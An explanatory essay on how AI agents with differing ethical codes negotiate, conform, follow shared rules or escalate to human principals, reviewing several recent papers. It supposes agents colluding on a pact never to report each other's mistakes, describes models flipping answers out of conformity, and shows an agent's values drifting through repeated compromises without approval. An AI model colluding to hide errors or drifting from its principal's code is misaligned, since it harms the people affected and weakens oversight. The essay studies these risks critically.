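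Since people must identify the sensitive situations beforehand, they could also decide every case before deployment. Liao, Pardo and colleagues, in an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, reply that stakeholders change over a device's lifetime, and that running Jiminy shows which stakeholder supported which decision. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) likewise suggests that arguments may make a decision easier to explain. This is an advantage over a merged score, from which a family can learn that privacy was overridden but not which norm overrode it.

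### Rules that agents make for themselves

Jiminy uses norms that people have written. In *Ethics by Agreement*, Nallur and Collier propose that agents develop their own norms through repeated interactions. Their proposal follows the philosopher David Hume's view that people's idea of right conduct emerges from social life.

The agents would play a tournament of different games. One might consist of 100 rounds of the Minority Game, in which players do best by choosing what few others choose, followed by 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that do well survive, and the others change their behavior or disappear. Nallur and Collier add three abilities to this familiar evolutionary set-up:

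- Each agent simulates the consequences of its possible actions before it chooses.
- Agents recognise one another from game to game, so a reputation earned in one game carries over to the next.
- An agent can propose a rule of conduct for a given context, and the others can accept or reject it.

A rule that most agents still follow at the end of a tournament becomes part of that society's ethics. Different agents may settle on different codes, which Nallur and Collier expect and welcome. Their paper describes work in progress and reports no results. No later test of the whole mechanism seems to have appeared.

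They foresee that a society of agents might settle on a stable code that people would find unpalatable. A constructed calculation shows how little it would take. Two agents agree never to report each other's mistakes. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, each gets 3 a round while both keep quiet. An agent that breaks the agreement gets 4 once, and both then get 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

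3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

which means that *d* must be at least 1/3. The agreement is therefore stable if the agents have even a one-in-three chance of meeting again. The people harmed by the mistakes don't appear in the calculation at all.

Nallur and Collier suggest a grammar that makes certain kinds of rule impossible to express. The grammar would block the bad rules designers think of, but a main reason for letting ethics emerge was that designers can't foresee every situation.

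### Training models to reach agreement

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a language model to settle differences by talking. They started with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, and generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas. In one pair, one persona adheres strictly to protocol and the other improvises. In each training dialogue, the model takes one persona and a frozen copy of it takes the other, and they have seven turns to agree on a concrete plan.

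A second model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether they have agreed. If they have, it scores the plan from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency, a standard from the same research group that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they haven't, the score is 0. The model holds eight dialogues on each dilemma, and training compares each score with the others:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

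Training makes what the model said in above-average dialogues more likely and what it said in below-average ones less likely. It applies to the conversation, not to the summary of the plan at the end. For example, if four dialogues score 0, 3, 4 and 5, their advantages are about −1.6, 0, 0.5 and 1.1. The dialogue that scored 0, which ended without agreement, therefore has the strongest effect on the model.

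GPT-5.2 tested the result by comparing pairs of answers to 100 new conflicts and choosing the answer in each pair that resolved the conflict better. The comparison included a version of Qwen3-14B trained for Collective Agency without any negotiation. Each model answered both by always choosing the most likely next word and by choosing with some randomness.

| Comparison | Wins with likeliest words | Wins with randomness |
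|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation, against the original | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Trained alone, against the original | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| Trained by negotiation, against trained alone | 67.7% | 72.8% |

Training by negotiation also reduced the average number of rounds to agreement from 2.13 to 1.60 when the model always chose the most likely next word, and from 2.07 to 1.64 when its choice included some randomness. The 57.1 per cent figure is weak evidence because results over three runs had a standard deviation of 9.8 points. More surprisingly, training a model alone towards a value (second row) improved its answers by that value's standard but made it worse at resolving conflicts. Developers who refine an agent's own ethical code may therefore make it less able to settle differences with other agents.

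In one test case, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality, and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The model trained by negotiation proposed guiding the client towards a voluntary confession. GPT-5.2 preferred this to the original model's plan for an anonymous disclosure, partly because that plan made freeing the prisoner sound too certain. But the winning answer also presents the prisoner's exoneration as certain. The hard question is what the therapist should do if the client refuses, and the excerpt in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' comparison doesn't address it.

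They acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise. The scoring encourages this, because a persona that rightly walks away from a bad plan scores 0, the same as one that is merely stubborn. The study also involves only two parties and trains a single model in self-play. Stastny and colleagues found that agents who cooperate with their training partners can fail with strangers, so the natural next test would pair this model with one from another developer. The results also don't show how much of the gain came from negotiating, since seeing so many dilemmas might have helped by itself.

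### Reasoned agreement or conformity

When two models end a discussion in agreement, one may have persuaded the other, or one may simply have given way. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found a way to tell these apart on questions with known answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasons.

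Of 5,200 answers, 37 per cent changed when the copy simply reconsidered. Of the rest, 29 per cent changed to another copy's answer once the copy saw the others' responses. The next table classifies the changes. Each row excludes answers that had already changed in a row above, and the second and third rows count only changes to an answer that another copy had given.

| Condition | Changes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
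|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reading their reasons as well | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Among the changes of answer that needed reasons, where reasons should help most if debate works as its advocates hope, slightly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Across all 4,900 sampled questions, the majority answer was right 77.35 per cent of the time whether the copies had read one another's reasons or reconsidered alone, but exchanging reasons used 57 per cent more tokens.

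A copy's accuracy depended heavily on how many of the others were right. In a controlled version, a copy facing four others was correct in 14.0 per cent of cases when one of them was right, 61.2 per cent when two were, and 89.2 per cent when three were. A lone dissenter with a good argument would probably struggle to persuade such a group. These were copies of GPT-4o, an old model, so the exact rates won't carry over. Even the share of answers that changed without any outside influence varied by model, from 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus.

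Disputes between ethical codes have no answer key, so an evaluator can't sort changes of mind into corrections and errors. But comparing the three conditions can still help show why an agent changed its verdict. If it changes its verdict as often when thinking alone as it does with a partner, the partner hasn't persuaded it. If the partner's verdict alone sways the agent as much as the partner's reasons do, the agent is probably conforming. The evaluator could also ask the agent again in private.

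In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of three models discussed moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflected privately. The groups leaned more towards utilitarian judgments than single models did. Discussion may therefore favour utilitarian codes, and two rule-based agents could talk each other into an act that neither code allows. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) has a deciding model discuss dilemmas with three others. In one dilemma, the models use a scale from 1 to 7 to choose between treating a young adult and a parent of three. Such a scale can reveal an agent moving towards its partner's view before its choice changes.

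### Common rules for agents that still disagree

Agents can also keep their own codes and follow shared rules when they interact, just as drivers with very different views of life all stop at red lights. They then need to know which rules apply and whether others will enforce them. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) distinguishes important rules from "silly" ones, which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, and argues that silly rules make a system of norms more robust and easier for newcomers to understand.

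Silly rules help newcomers because they come up often and are easy to test. Suppose an important rule applies in one encounter out of 100. A newcomer that watches ten encounters has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it in use (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A rule about how to greet a partner applies every time, so the newcomer soon learns whether the community corrects those who break its rules. Inferring from trivial rules that important ones are also followed is riskier with software, because a maker can easily program an agent to follow every trivial rule and ignore an important one.

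Leibo and colleagues give conventions a larger role. In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they ask what makes conduct fitting in a particular setting, since an assistant that writes comedy shouldn't behave like one that handles customer complaints. In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025), they doubt that rational agents would converge on a single ethics given enough discussion. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and look for ways to manage it, including rules that communities can adapt and several centres of authority.

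Shared rules suit agents from different makers because the agents can work together without first resolving a moral disagreement. But a rule can be public, stable and easy to follow and still be unjust, as racial segregation on buses in the American South was. In a hypothetical example, delivery robots from several companies share a charging station and adopt the rule that the newest model charges first. The rule prevents collisions and queues, but customers of the company with the oldest robots always get their parcels last. A robot that charges out of turn to deliver medicine looks like a cheat, and the others may punish it.

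Defenders of public rules can reply that outsiders can at least see the rules and object to them, which is much harder with a compromise that two agents reach in private. The strength of that reply depends on the procedure for changing the rules. Someone has to be responsible for each rule, hear complaints from the people it affects, and specify when an agent may break it. Without such a procedure, agents should use conventions for matters where nobody minds much which rule is chosen, such as which side to pass on, and not to decide who regularly goes without.

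### Narrowing the task, refusing and escalating

Agents can sometimes work around a dispute without settling it. In another constructed example, two agents plan food deliveries for two charities that share a van. One agent's code gives priority to the people in greatest need, and the other's to reaching as many people as possible. They agree about 90 of the day's 100 parcels, so they can narrow the task to those 90, send the van, and deal with the other ten separately. Narrowing works when the undisputed part is useful on its own and carrying it out doesn't also settle the disputed part. If the 90 parcels fill the van, sending it means the other ten will wait, which settles the dispute about them.

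An agent should refuse a joint task when the task requires something its code forbids, such as handing out food that is past its safety date, and can't be narrowed to avoid it. The agent should refuse before others depend on its help, and tell its partner which part it won't do. Refusing halfway through can cause more harm than either agent's code would accept.

Escalation means handing the decision to the human principals. It is worthwhile when

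(chance that a principal would reject the agents' decision) × (loss if so) > cost of asking

Suppose the agents estimate a 20 per cent chance that one of the charities would object to how they allocate the ten parcels, and the delay from asking would mean a loss of 2 points. If a family would go hungry over a weekend, the loss might be 30 points. The expected loss is then 6, so the agents should ask. If the van runs again in the morning, the loss might be 3 and the expected loss 0.6, so they should decide for themselves and record what they did. The 20 per cent estimate is the weak point, because an agent that misunderstands its principal will also misjudge how likely the principal is to object.

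If agents asked a manager about everything, two hundred questions a day at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) studies when a group of language models should act and when it should ask a person. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to set a cut-off for which answers go on a shortlist, so that the shortlist contains the right answer in, say, 95 per cent of similar cases. The system can then act when the shortlist has one entry and ask a person when it has several.

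The paper warns that its method does not guarantee safety in any individual case or subgroup. The average can be 95 per cent even if the rate is only 60 per cent on the hardest tenth of cases, provided it is about 99 per cent on the rest. The paper's tests use multiple-choice questions with right answers. For ethical disputes, designers could replace those answers with the principals' past decisions, but the system would then predict what those people would say rather than what is right.

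The agents should escalate a dispute to both principals. If only one hears of it, that person in effect decides for the other. The principals may also disagree or fail to answer in time, so they need to choose a safe default beforehand, such as leaving the disputed parcels in the cold store.

### What developers tell their models about other agents

Developers have begun to include such guidance in their published codes. Anthropic's constitution (2026) says Claude should treat the agents it works with much as it would treat colleagues, extending courtesy and reasonable good faith but also raising disagreements and refusing to take part in illicit behavior. If another agent isn't one of Claude's principals, Claude should treat its instructions as information, not as orders. The constitution's test for messages between agents is whether the human principals would approve of them if they fully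 understood them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, gives no authority by default to tool outputs or quoted text, so the model doesn't have to follow a request from another agent that arrives in either form. For longer tasks, the model should keep to an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must stop for approval.

Both documents focus more on protecting a model and its principals from a bad partner than on finding a joint plan with a good one. A Claude agent and an OpenAI agent that follow them should be able to disagree openly and know when to involve people, but they would still need a tie-break rule from somewhere else.

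### May agents settle ethical differences without their principals?

One reason to let agents settle differences without consulting their principals is that the agents may have thousands of small disagreements a day, and a principal who had to rule on each might as well do the work personally. People already give employees and lawyers this kind of discretion. Delay can also be a moral failure, as when an ambulance waits for two dispatch systems to get approval from their managers. And agents that follow a rule both principals approved in advance aren't really acting without them.

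However, an agent has no authority to give away what its principal or a third party is entitled to. Evidence on discussion between models also suggests that agreement may come from conformity, and two agents that agree for bad reasons will have no disagreement to refer to a person. Agents may also coordinate well on something that nobody else should want, such as the pact never to report each other's mistakes. Anantaprayoon and colleagues, who trained a model specifically to resolve conflicts of values, say that people should remain responsible for final decisions, particularly when the stakes are high.

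The objections are strongest when a settlement is irreversible, affects outsiders or changes an agent's ethical code. They are weak when two agents choose between delivery routes under a rule their principals have read. It therefore makes sense to let agents settle reversible disputes within limits that both principals have set, provided they keep a record that people can inspect and challenge.

Those limits should cover how long a settlement lasts. Suppose an agent gives privacy a weight of 0.8 and meets three partners in turn, each with a weight of 0.4. If it moves its weight halfway to its partner's each time, the weight falls to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.45. After three compromises that each look fair, the agent has given up seven-eighths of its original difference from its partners, without its principal's approval. A settlement should therefore lapse after one task, so that the agent meets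 its next partner with the code its principal chose.
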